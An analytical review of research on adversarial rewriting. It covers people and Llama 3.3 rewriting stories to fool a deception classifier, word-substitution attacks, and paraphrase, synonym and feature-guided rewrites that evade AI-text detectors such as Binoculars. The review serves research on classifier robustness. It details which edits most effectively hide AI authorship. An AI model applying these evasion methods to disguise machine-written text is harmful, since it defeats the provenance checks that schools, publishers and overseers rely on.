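As of October 2026, no published study seems to have pruned a language model's whole rewrite in this way using only labels. LBA applies the same idea on a smaller scale, restoring original words after replacing them with synonyms. The closest method is "rewrite and rollback" (*R&R*; Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021). It repeatedly masks three neighbouring words and has BERT fill the gap, usually keeping the new words if they improve a combined score for fluency, similarity and the classifier's probabilities. After every ten steps, it takes each version that already fools the classifier and finds the smallest set of single-word changes that would restore the original. It then tries those changes from right to left, keeping each one only if the text stays misclassified.

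The rollback step needs only the classifier's labels, but the rewriting step needs its probabilities and many queries. The attack works on 50 copies of a text for up to 200 steps, which could take 10,000 queries even without the rollbacks. The rollback step also undoes single words rather than atomic edits, so it can undo only part of a changed phrase. Xu and colleagues accept that this may cause grammatical errors and rely on later rewriting to fix them.

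When only examples with a similarity to the original above 0.95 counted as successes, rewrite and rollback fooled a BERT classifier on 63.4% of short film reviews, compared with 48.4% for CLARE and 26.0% for TextFooler. LBA had a higher success rate on short film reviews with only 50 queries, but its examples had an average similarity of 0.85 by the same measure, so many would not have counted.

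## People and language models rewriting against the same deception classifier

A single success rate can hide large differences between moving texts out of a class and moving them into it. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) measured the two directions separately in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They gave people and a language model the same instructions for attacking a classifier meant to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones. Some attackers had to make an invented story pass as true, and others had to make a true story look invented.

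### The experiment

The stories come from the Hippocorpus collection. One group of writers described something that had happened to them in the previous six months. A second group received short summaries of these events and made up stories to match. Pfründer and colleagues treat the made-up stories as lies. They shortened each story in both groups to about 500 characters and fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type as BERT, on 4,542 of them.

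The classifier labelled 78% of 505 other stories correctly, but its accuracy was only 51% to 59% on four collections of a different kind, including hotel reviews and court testimony. It had therefore learned to recognise invented stories of this sort, but was a poor detector of lies in general.

The human attackers were 330 English speakers recruited online. The language model, Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, also made 330 attacks. Attackers had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one. Each rewrite had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. The attack ended as soon as the label changed.

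Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Otherwise some attackers would have started close to the decision boundary and needed only a tiny change to flip the label.

### Success in each direction

The table shows the results after exclusions. The counts follow from the percentages and sample sizes in the paper.

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
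|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 69 of 131 (52.7%) | 145 of 160 (90.6%) |
| Make a truth pass as a lie | 48 of 92 (52.2%) | 5 of 118 (4.2%) |
| Both together | 117 of 223 (52.5%) | 150 of 278 (54.0%) |

The combined rates are almost equal, although Llama nearly always succeeded at one task and almost never at the other. An untargeted success rate, like those in many BODEGA tests, would not show this difference between the tasks.

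Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, predicted that truths would be harder to disguise as lies than the reverse, because people and language models both tend to assume that a statement is true. Pfründer and colleagues similarly explain Llama's results by suggesting that a rewrite removes signs of lying and the classifier then defaults to "true". But ModernBERT did not favour "true" on unattacked stories, where it recognised 83% of the lies and 73% of the truths. People also did equally well against it in both directions, so the asymmetry probably has more to do with how Llama rewrites than with the classifier.

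People needed more attempts than Llama, although Pfründer and colleagues had expected them to need fewer. People reached their largest change in the classifier's confidence after 4.45 attempts on average, compared with 3.04 for Llama. The averages for people and Llama were 4.21 and 2.39 for lies, and 4.70 and 3.87 for truths. The difference for truths was not statistically significant.

This measure is not very informative about failed attacks. If Llama lowered the classifier's confidence by two points on its first attempt and did worse on the next nine, the attack would count as taking one attempt. Among successful attacks, people averaged 3.34 attempts and Llama 2.02, but a statistical model that allowed for differences between stories found no reliable gap.

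### The excluded attacks

Pfründer and colleagues excluded 159 of the 660 attacks, for three reasons:

- In 52 of Llama's attacks, at least one rewrite was more than 20 words too short. The web page prevented people from submitting such rewrites.
- 37 people failed at least two of three attention checks.
- 70 human rewrites came lowest in a test of whether they had kept the original meaning.

For the test of meaning, 349 other people rated from 1 to 5 how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the story. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. Pfründer and colleagues then kept all of Llama's rewrites but removed human rewrites, starting with the lowest rated, until the statistical evidence that they differed from the originals fell below ten to one.

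This procedure makes the two groups more alike on average, but it holds individual rewrites to different standards. A poor rewrite by Llama could stay because Llama's average was high, while an equally poor human rewrite was removed. The remaining human rewrites may still be somewhat less faithful than Llama's, since a ratio just under ten to one is considerable evidence of a difference.

The removals could have changed the human success rate in either direction. Rewrites that alter the meaning may fool a classifier more easily, in which case removing them lowered the rate. The combined human rate before removal could have been anywhere from 40%, if all 70 removed rewrites had failed, to 64%, if all had succeeded.

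The difference between the two directions is too large for these exclusions to explain. Even if all 70 removed rewrites had been failed attempts to disguise a truth, people would have succeeded on 48 of 162 truths, or 30%. If all 70 had been successful attempts to disguise a lie, people would have succeeded on 139 of 201 lies, or 69%.

Llama's excluded attacks don't explain why it succeeded more often on lies than on truths. Another language model in the same trial had only one attack excluded, leaving 191 on lies and 138 on truths, so Llama probably had about 31 attacks on lies and 20 on truths excluded. If every excluded attack on a lie had failed, Llama's success rate on lies would still be about 76%. If every excluded attack on a truth had succeeded, its success rate on truths would be about 18%.

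However, the summaries are a weak test of whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. A rewrite can drop the time of day, a name or a joke and still fit a three-sentence summary. Fluent writing may also get a better rating.

### Why accuracy and AUC disagree

Pfründer and colleagues also measured the classifier with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true stories a classifier accepts as true against the share of lies it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true story scores higher for truth than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 1 means that every true story scores above every lie, and random scores would give 0.5.

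| Stories | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 505 test stories, unattacked | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| After human attacks | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| After Llama's attacks | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Accuracy depends on one threshold, here 0.5, while AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two lies score 0.60 and 0.70 and two truths score 0.80 and 0.90. The classifier labels all four true, so its accuracy is 50%. But both truths score above both lies, so the AUC is 1.

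Llama's attacks had a similar effect. The classifier still labelled 113 of the 118 truths correctly but only 15 of the 160 lies, for an accuracy of 46% (128/278). On average, the attacks lowered its confidence in the correct label by 59 percentage points for lies and 9 points for truths. If both groups had started at 90% confidence, the average lie would have ended with a truth score of about 0.69 and the average truth with 0.81. Most lies scored high enough to be labelled true, but many still scored lower than most truths.

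People lowered the classifier's confidence by 39 points for lies and 34 for truths. From the same starting point, the averages would be 0.49 for lies and 0.56 for truths, so the two groups overlap much more and the AUC is lower.

Pfründer and colleagues had predicted that rewriting by people and by Llama would each reduce the classifier's AUC to chance, which is 0.5. Neither did, as the 95% intervals were 0.51 to 0.66 for people and 0.71 to 0.83 for Llama. They compare these results with an AUC of 0.86 on unattacked stories, but that figure includes stories the classifier got wrong or was unsure about. The attacked stories were all ones it had labelled correctly with high confidence, so its AUC and accuracy on them were 1 before the attack. Both attacks therefore lowered AUC by more than the comparison with 0.86 suggests, and Llama's lowered it from 1 to 0.77.

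Someone who wants a lie believed has no reason to disguise truths, and for that person Llama's success rate was far higher, so the higher AUC after Llama's attacks doesn't make it the less dangerous attacker. The classifier's owner could raise the threshold to catch more rewritten lies, but this would also reject more true stories. Llama stopped as soon as the score crossed 0.5, and an attacker facing a higher threshold could keep rewriting.

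### What the attackers changed

To find out how the attackers had worked, Pfründer and colleagues compared 30 linguistic features of each story before and after the attack, 26 of them taken from theories of deception. According to one theory, Reality Monitoring, memories of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail, while invented accounts contain more traces of thinking. They scored each story on this by adding the percentages of words about perception, about emotion, and about space, motion or time, then subtracting the percentage of words about thinking.

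The table shows the average change in four features.

| Feature | People, lie to truth | People, truth to lie | Llama, lie to truth | Llama, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Words about thinking, in percentage points | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +4.03 | +1.95 | +7.13 | +8.95 |
| Number of sentences | −3.60 | −0.77 | −4.87 | −3.55 |

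People changed the first two features in opposite directions depending on the task, as the theory predicts. Llama raised the Reality Monitoring score and cut words about thinking even when asked to make a truth look like a lie. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of how lies read, even if they cannot put it into words, whereas the language model makes generic changes that signal truth. They suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may have left the models without a usable representation of deceptive language.

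Most of the increase in Llama's Reality Monitoring score must have come from its use of more emotional words and fewer words about thinking. Across both tasks, its words about space, motion and time fell by 2.05 percentage points, and its words about perception rose by only 0.59. By subtraction, its emotional words rose by about 2.1 points. Llama's rewrites also used longer words and more nouns and adjectives. These changes look more like polishing the prose than adding the vivid detail found in real memories.

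One invented story describes a day out with a niece. The writer picks her up at about nine, and they abandon their diets for waffles with cream and blueberries. The classifier labelled the story a lie with 84% confidence. One person kept the time and the diet but loosened the style, and on this first attempt the classifier labelled the story true with 77.7% confidence. Llama's first version left out both details and ended with a line about "lasting memories". The classifier still labelled it a lie, but with only 50.4% confidence.

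Some participants described deliberate strategies. One tried to make a true story look like a lie by sounding callous, for instance by writing that a neighbour "dropped dead" instead of "passed away". Successful human attackers mentioned changing details more often than unsuccessful ones, 31% compared with 12%.

Pfründer and colleagues preregistered the comparison of success in the two directions, but their linguistic analysis was largely exploratory. They used a stricter significance threshold (0.01) and corrected for testing many features. They measured how the texts changed but did not test which changes affected the classifier's output. Applying the atomic edits of a successful human rewrite one at a time would have shown whether the added words about thinking mattered or something else in the rewrite did.

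People may also have learned from the feedback. Pfründer and colleagues argue that this was not the whole explanation, but in successful human attacks the classifier's confidence fell gradually from one attempt to the next. Because all the attacks were on one classifier with little ability to detect other lies, people may have found its quirks instead of valid signs of deception. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with several classifiers and human judges.

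### Paraphrases move text in a preferred direction

Pfründer and colleagues also asked Llama to paraphrase the stories once, in a prompt that didn't mention lies, truth or a classifier. The table compares these paraphrases with Llama's first attempt in the main experiment.

| Instruction | Lies then labelled true | Truths then labelled lies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| Change the classifier's decision | 53.8% | 0.0% |

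The adversarial instruction raised Llama's first-attempt success on lies by 18 percentage points, which Pfründer and colleagues take as evidence that Llama was applying a strategy. Plain paraphrasing achieved about two thirds of the adversarial instruction's first-attempt success rate. Neither instruction had any real effect on truths, with both lowering the classifier's confidence by about one point. Further attempts raised Llama's success on lies from 53.8% to 90.6%. The control allowed only one paraphrase per story, so it is unclear how much of this increase came from the feedback rather than from having more tries.

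Other studies have found that language models change texts in consistent ways. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models revised 300 personal narratives. When asked for a general improvement, all three shifted each of the 13 measured features of style in the same direction, for example using a more varied vocabulary and fewer contractions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone. Llama's rewrites fit this pattern for nouns and adjectives, but the share of words such as "I" and "we" hardly changed.

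This preferred direction helps an attacker against some classifiers but not others. Kleinberg and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo rewrite lies from the same collection of stories to appear truthful to people. A fine-tuned language model detected 80% of the lies before rewriting and 65% after. A simpler classifier based on word counts was unaffected, detecting 80% before and 81% after. The direction can also work against an attacker who wants to spread falsehoods. Leite and colleagues' persuasive rewrites made a fact-checking classifier reject many true claims but accept few false ones.

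An attacker can use information about the classifier to guide the rewrites. Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o which ten words or phrases mattered most to the word-count classifier and what probability the classifier gave each story of being true. The classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, and it detected only 55% of the lies. Rewrites aimed at human readers left its accuracy at 63%. The study covered only lies rewritten as truths. Giving a model the same kind of information for rewriting truths as lies would test whether it cannot write deceptively or only lacks information about what this classifier responds to.

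Pfründer and colleagues chose Llama over Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 because it was the most effective overall. All three models did better on lies than on truths, but Qwen did better than Llama on truths, lowering the classifier's confidence by 17 points on average, compared with just under 10 for Llama.

These results mean that generating more whole-text paraphrases may not help an attack if they all move the text away from the desired class. Splitting the paraphrases into small edits could help if a few edits push towards that class but the others outweigh them, because a search like TREPAT's could keep only the useful ones. If every edit pushes the wrong way, no combination is likely to work. Pfründer and colleagues did not split their rewrites, so it is unclear which case applies to Llama's failures.

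Simpler attacks can also work better on one class than on another. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), an attack cut a classifier's accuracy to 20% on one class but only to 60% on the other. The attack altered words so that the classifier treated them as "unknown". In a collection of emails, 70% of unknown words were in spam, so these changes would tend to push any email towards the spam label. The paper suggests that such a bias may explain the uneven results.

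### People against word-replacement algorithms

In an earlier study, people needed far fewer attempts than algorithms to fool a classifier. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 people to fool a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews by replacing single words. Participants saw the classifier's confidence after each change, and the web page highlighted the words that influenced it most. Four algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews. The last two columns of the table cover only successful examples, and the query counts cover only those that also kept the original sentiment.

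| Attacker | Success | Sentiment kept | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE-R | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO, a particle swarm search | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

One reviewer wrote that it "boggles the mind" how big stars could appear in one of the dullest films ever. A participant changed "boggles" to "amazes" and "dullest" to "simplest", and the classifier's label switched to positive. Human judges still found the edited review clearly negative and almost as natural as the original.

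In this study's published figures, people preserved sentiment in only 58% of their successful examples, less often than any of the algorithms did. People's successful examples did not differ significantly from the algorithms' in naturalness. But Pfründer and colleagues describe the study as showing that human examples remained valid more often than automated ones.

People's advantage was that they used fewer queries. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this advantage because it leaves out the queries used to find the influential words, and because Mozes and colleagues did not test the algorithms with only about ten queries.

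Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, looked at the word choices in the examples that had kept their sentiment. People and algorithms both tended to replace words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling", but this tendency was much weaker in people. People's replacements were closer in meaning to the original words than those of every algorithm except GeneticAttack. People replaced emotive words slightly more often, 22.9% of the time compared with 16.5% to 21.8% for the algorithms. Attacks on more influential words were more likely to succeed, though the correlation was weak (0.26).

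People can use their knowledge of the language to guess which words matter. A language model can also draw on such knowledge, and it rewrites the whole text at once. This may be why Llama needed no more attempts than people did against the deception classifier, although most of its changes were the same whichever label was the target.

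## Paraphrase and detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text are classifiers that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Researchers test them on large public collections that include several altered versions of the same texts, so they can compare the size of a change with its effect. An AI-written text is still AI-written after another language model rewords it, even if its meaning changes. In misinformation filtering, by contrast, a rewrite that alters the claim may also change the correct label.

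### How much of a text a paraphrase changes

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, measured how much paraphrasing changed texts in RAID, a public benchmark that contains human texts, AI-written counterparts and altered versions. They divided the token edit distance between the original and the altered text by the length of the longer text. In 5,149 AI-written texts, paraphrasing changed a median of 61.3% of the tokens, and more than half of the tokens in 79.8% of the texts.

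By the same measure, the full rewrite of the sentence about food prices changes 50% of the tokens, so most RAID paraphrases change a larger share. Some of the tokens counted as changed may be words that only changed position.

Replacing words with synonyms changed a median of only 18.3% of the tokens but did more damage. The table below shows this for three detectors, which all use a language model to calculate each token's probability. AI-written text tends to consist of high-probability tokens.

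- Log likelihood averages the logarithms of these probabilities.
- The entropy gap compares how surprising each token is with how surprising the model expected it to be.
- Binoculars makes a similar comparison using two related language models.

Li and colleagues set each detector's cutoff to flag about 5% of human-written texts. The last three columns give the share of AI-written texts that scored above the cutoff.

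| Change to the AI-written text | Median share of tokens changed | Binoculars | Entropy gap | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 61.3% |
| Misspellings | 1.2% | 78.4% | 72.3% | 58.1% |
| Changed capitalisation | 4.0% | 74.1% | 65.4% | 45.0% |
| Extra spaces | 12.4% | 70.1% | 55.8% | 37.7% |
| Synonyms | 18.3% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 13.7% |
| Paraphrase | 61.3% | 80.8% | 75.8% | 27.9% |

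Detectors catch fewer texts as the share of changed tokens grows, up to synonym replacement, but paraphrasing does less damage than synonym replacement despite changing more than three times as many tokens. All seven detectors in the study caught more paraphrased texts than texts with synonyms, although for one of them the difference was only half a point. Binoculars and the entropy gap caught as many paraphrases as originals. Log likelihood lost more than half of its detections to paraphrasing and even more to synonyms.

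The detection rates suggest that paraphrasing made the words less predictable and also raised the model's expected surprise. Log likelihood missed many paraphrases, and the detection rate of a detector that uses only expected surprise fell from 34.7% to 11.9%. The paraphraser is itself a language model, so its words probably suit their new context about as well as the old words suited the old one. Detectors that compare actual with expected surprise would then give the original and the paraphrase similar scores. A synonym, by contrast, puts a less expected word into a context that otherwise stays much the same.

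Two changes that readers cannot see are further evidence that the amount of change explains little about whether a detector catches a text. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets altered a median of 96.3% of the tokens, and inserting invisible characters altered 98.4%. Yet Binoculars caught 37.6% of the texts with lookalike letters and 99.1% of those with invisible characters.

### A detection method that assumes limited editing

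Li and colleagues mainly aimed to make detectors less sensitive to edits. In their theory, each token of an edited AI text follows the AI's usual probabilities with probability 1 − ε and comes from another source with probability ε. That source can be anything and can adapt to the text so far.

They prove that reliable detection is possible in sufficiently long texts only if:

ε < 1 − e^(−D₀)

D₀ measures how much the AI's word choices differ from those of the most similar human writer. Each human writer's score is the largest ratio, over all tokens and contexts, of the AI's probability to the writer's. D₀ is the logarithm of the lowest score.

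Suppose there are only two words, and the AI uses the first 40% of the time while the most similar human uses it 10% of the time. The multiple is 4, so the limit is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. If an editor replaces 75% of the AI's words, the remaining uses of the first word make up 0.25 × 40% = 10% of the text. If every replacement is the second word, the edited text has exactly the human's proportions, and no detector could tell it from the human's. If the AI used the first word only 20% of the time, the limit would be 50%.

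The theory therefore sets no fixed limit on the share of changed tokens. The 50% figure comes from the experiments, in which Li and colleagues tuned one version of their method on texts with up to half of their tokens changed. Four in five paraphrases change more than half of the tokens.

Aside from their size, paraphrases also fit the mixture model poorly because it assumes that the unedited tokens still follow the AI's original probabilities. A paraphraser rewrites whole passages, so even the words it keeps appear in new contexts. The new words also come from a language model and may look as AI-written as the ones they replaced, so a paraphrase that changes 61% of the tokens may not remove 61% of the evidence.

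Clipping limits how much any single token can count against AI authorship. Suppose nine tokens each score +1 for AI and one edited token scores −20. The average is −1.1, which indicates a human author. If clipping raises every score below −2 to −2, the average becomes +0.7.

Clipping recovered most of the detection lost when human passages replaced part of an AI text. In a separate test on news articles, stories and encyclopaedia passages, randomly placed human passages covering about 20% of the text cut Binoculars' detection rate from 92.0% to 58.8%, and clipping raised it to 85.7%. Replacing a fifth of the text with human writing lowered detection far more than a paraphrase of three fifths of the tokens did on RAID, though the comparison is loose because the texts differ.

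On paraphrases, tuning selected no clipping for Binoculars or the entropy gap, which paraphrasing had not weakened. Clipping improved two weaker detectors by 8 and 9 percentage points but did not improve log likelihood. Clipping is designed for a few extreme tokens, but a paraphrase spreads its changes over the whole text.

Clipping raises every token probability below a set minimum to that minimum, which was about 2% in the tuned setting. It increased Binoculars' detection rate on AI texts altered with synonyms from 43.6% to 49.9%, but lowered the rate on unaltered AI texts from 80.0% to 70.7%. Clipping reduces the effect of many of the synonyms, but it also discards evidence that distinguishes human writing from AI writing.

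### Better ranking but fewer detections

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on 720 AI-written and 1,440 human texts from RAID. DIPPER, a language model built for paraphrasing, reworded each text once. Shill and Nandi set the cutoff to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

They also report AUROC, the same metric as the AUC in the deception experiment. Here it measures how often a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Three of the nine detectors are versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different scoring models.

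| Detector | AUROC, original → paraphrased | AI texts caught at the 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 → 0.935 | 74% → 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.828 → 0.913 | 69% → 59% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 0.763 → 0.907 | 58% → 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 0.725 → 0.849 | 38% → 26% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 → 0.814 | 23% → 19% |
| RADAR (trained against a paraphraser) | 0.874 → 0.857 | 24% → 21% |
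| Lastde | 0.840 → 0.814 | 41% → 18% |
| Log rank | 0.771 → 0.708 | 23% → 7% |
| Log likelihood | 0.752 → 0.693 | 21% → 6% |

Paraphrasing raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors, but all nine detected fewer AI-written texts. This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole range of scores, while the detection rate depends only on how many AI-written texts score above the cutoff.

Suppose ten human texts score 1, 2, ..., 10, and the detector flags anything above 10. Seven AI texts score 15 and three score 0. The detector catches 70% of the AI texts, and the AUROC is also 0.70, because seven AI texts score above every human text and three score above none. After paraphrasing, six AI texts score 12 and four score 8.5. The detector now catches only 60%, but the AUROC rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, because the four lower texts each score above eight of the ten human texts.

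Shill and Nandi report that paraphrasing made the scores of AI texts more uniform, which fits this pattern. Before paraphrasing, the scores depended heavily on which model had written the text. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on text from ChatGPT but only 0.430, worse than guessing, on some text from MPT, an older open model. Rewriting all the AI texts with one paraphraser probably raised the lowest scores and lowered some of the highest. They also mention that paraphrasing moves human texts towards the AI side, but this cannot explain the higher AUROC in the table, because the table compares paraphrased AI texts with unaltered human ones.

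The same pattern could explain why Binoculars lost no detections in Li and colleagues' test, which used a looser 5% cutoff. Some paraphrased texts may score too low for the 1% cutoff but high enough for the 5% one. The difference between the two studies could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for Binoculars' loss at the 1% cutoff runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points. Shill and Nandi set the cutoff using half of the human texts, so it depends on roughly the seven highest of 720 scores. Smaller losses such as RADAR's could easily be noise.

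A university or publisher that uses a detector has to choose a cutoff, so the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate is more relevant to it than AUROC. Paraphrasing would seem to help Binoculars if the detector were judged by AUROC alone.

### The paraphraser's own traces

Shill and Nandi conclude that DIPPER adds its own traces to a text without removing the original model's. To test this, they also paraphrased the human texts and scored them against the same cutoff. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, up from 1%. The three versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20%. Log likelihood and log rank flagged almost none, so only some detectors pick up the traces.

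Paraphrasing both the human and the AI texts lowered AUROC for all nine detectors, and the drop was statistically significant for eight. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.935 when only the AI texts were paraphrased, but fell to 0.81 when both were. The rise therefore came largely from detecting paraphrased text. But 0.81 is still far above the chance level of 0.5, so the paraphrases also retained some evidence of whether a human or an AI wrote the original.

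A second collection gave a similar result for back-translation. Back-translating only the AI texts raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.956, while back-translating the human texts as well lowered it to 0.554. At the 1% cutoff, RADAR flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts.

Shill and Nandi count these as false accusations, which is debatable. If a language model has reworded every sentence of a person's essay, a detector that calls the result AI-written is at least partly right. Flagging a human text with added invisible characters is more clearly a false accusation, because every word is still the person's own. Binoculars flagged 62% of such texts, so its 99.1% detection rate on AI texts with the same change is weak evidence that it can recognise AI writing.

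They also tried paraphrasing as a defence, rewording each incoming text five times and scoring the results. A similar defence by Chai and colleagues had helped a rumour detector, but this one lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on 100 human and 100 AI texts. A paraphrase should preserve the content that a rumour detector partly relies on, but it overwrites some of the traces of the writer that an AI-text detector needs.

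In this test, paraphrasing lowered the average score from 4.56 to −0.50 for AI texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts, so both moved towards the human side. It also made the two groups more alike, reducing the gap between their averages from 4.80 to 1.18. These averages don't fully match Shill and Nandi's view that paraphrasing makes text look more machine-like.

### Choosing what to change

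Shill and Nandi also found that replacing words with synonyms could evade detection more often than a full paraphrase. The replacements changed a median of 21% of the words, and seven of the nine detectors caught fewer of these texts than of the paraphrased ones. Binoculars caught 30%, compared with 68% of the paraphrases. The other two detectors, log likelihood and log rank, caught slightly more. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the originals gave the texts with synonyms 0.92 and the paraphrases 0.87, but such measures can miss changes of meaning.

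DIPPER was not designed to evade these detectors, and Shill and Nandi point out that paraphrasers built for that purpose can still evade them. They cite a study in which a paraphraser trained with reinforcement learning reduced the average detection rate at a 1% cutoff to 0.1%. A paper at NeurIPS 2025 also found that detector-guided paraphrasing evades detection more effectively than plain paraphrasing.

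*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it measures both how much each rewrite changed the text and how often it fooled the detector. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to something specific, such as the word "thorough", so people can often describe in plain language what it detects.

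Dugan and colleagues built detectors that add up the evidence from such features. They tested three versions on general text and three on academic peer reviews, using 2,500 AI-written documents from each collection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google language model, rewrote the documents, given either general instructions to sound more human or information about the features the detector used.

The unguided rewrites changed 24% to 39% of the words. Rewrites guided by the features changed only 6% to 29% in one pass, yet they flipped two to ten times as many documents from "AI" to "human". The simplest unguided instruction flipped at most 8.7% of documents and often none. With up to three guided passes, the rewrites changed 11% to 38% of the words, and the paper's main text reports success rates of 60% to 100%.

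One of the six detectors was an exception, which the main text doesn't mention. Guided rewriting of peer reviews flipped only 3.4% of its decisions after one pass and 21.8% after three. Dugan and colleagues explain that the detector's evidence was spread over about 150 features, so removing a few made little difference. Well-chosen small changes work best when a detector relies on a few strong cues.

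The guided test assumes that the rewriter can see the detector's active features and score, which an outsider normally cannot. It therefore measures how much the detector depends on particular cues, more than it estimates what an outsider could achieve. Dugan and colleagues also did not measure whether the rewrites in this test kept the original meaning.

Many of the cues are very narrow. "Thorough" was one of the strongest signs of AI authorship for a detector of Llama-written reviews. It appeared in 79,708 AI-written reviews but only 9,606 human ones. "Seem" and "seems", used to express an opinion, were signs of human authorship for a detector of GPT-4o reviews. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the peer-review collection is artificially easy, because nearly every detector they trained on it was almost perfect. Detectors trained on more varied text may depend less on single words.

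They also tested features one at a time, which resembles testing atomic edits separately. They asked the language model to reword a text to remove one feature, then compared the change in the detector's score with the change from switching that feature off inside the detector. The two changes had the same direction for 89% to 99% of features for peer reviews and 60% to 81% for general text. The figure for general text was lower partly because some common features respond to punctuation, which a rewrite can rarely remove.

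As in the deception experiment, paraphrasing degraded the detectors' ranking less than their decisions. For one detector of general text, AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82.

Whether a rewrite fools an AI-text detector depends more on which changes it makes than on how many. When the same language model rewrote the same documents with and without guidance, the smaller rewrites usually fooled the detectors more often. Size still has some effect, since additional guided passes changed more words and caused detectors to misclassify more documents. Effective changes can sometimes be chosen without access to the detector. The RAID tests gave every detector the same texts with synonyms swapped in, so the swaps could not have been tailored to any one detector, yet most detectors caught fewer of these texts than of the much more heavily reworded paraphrases.
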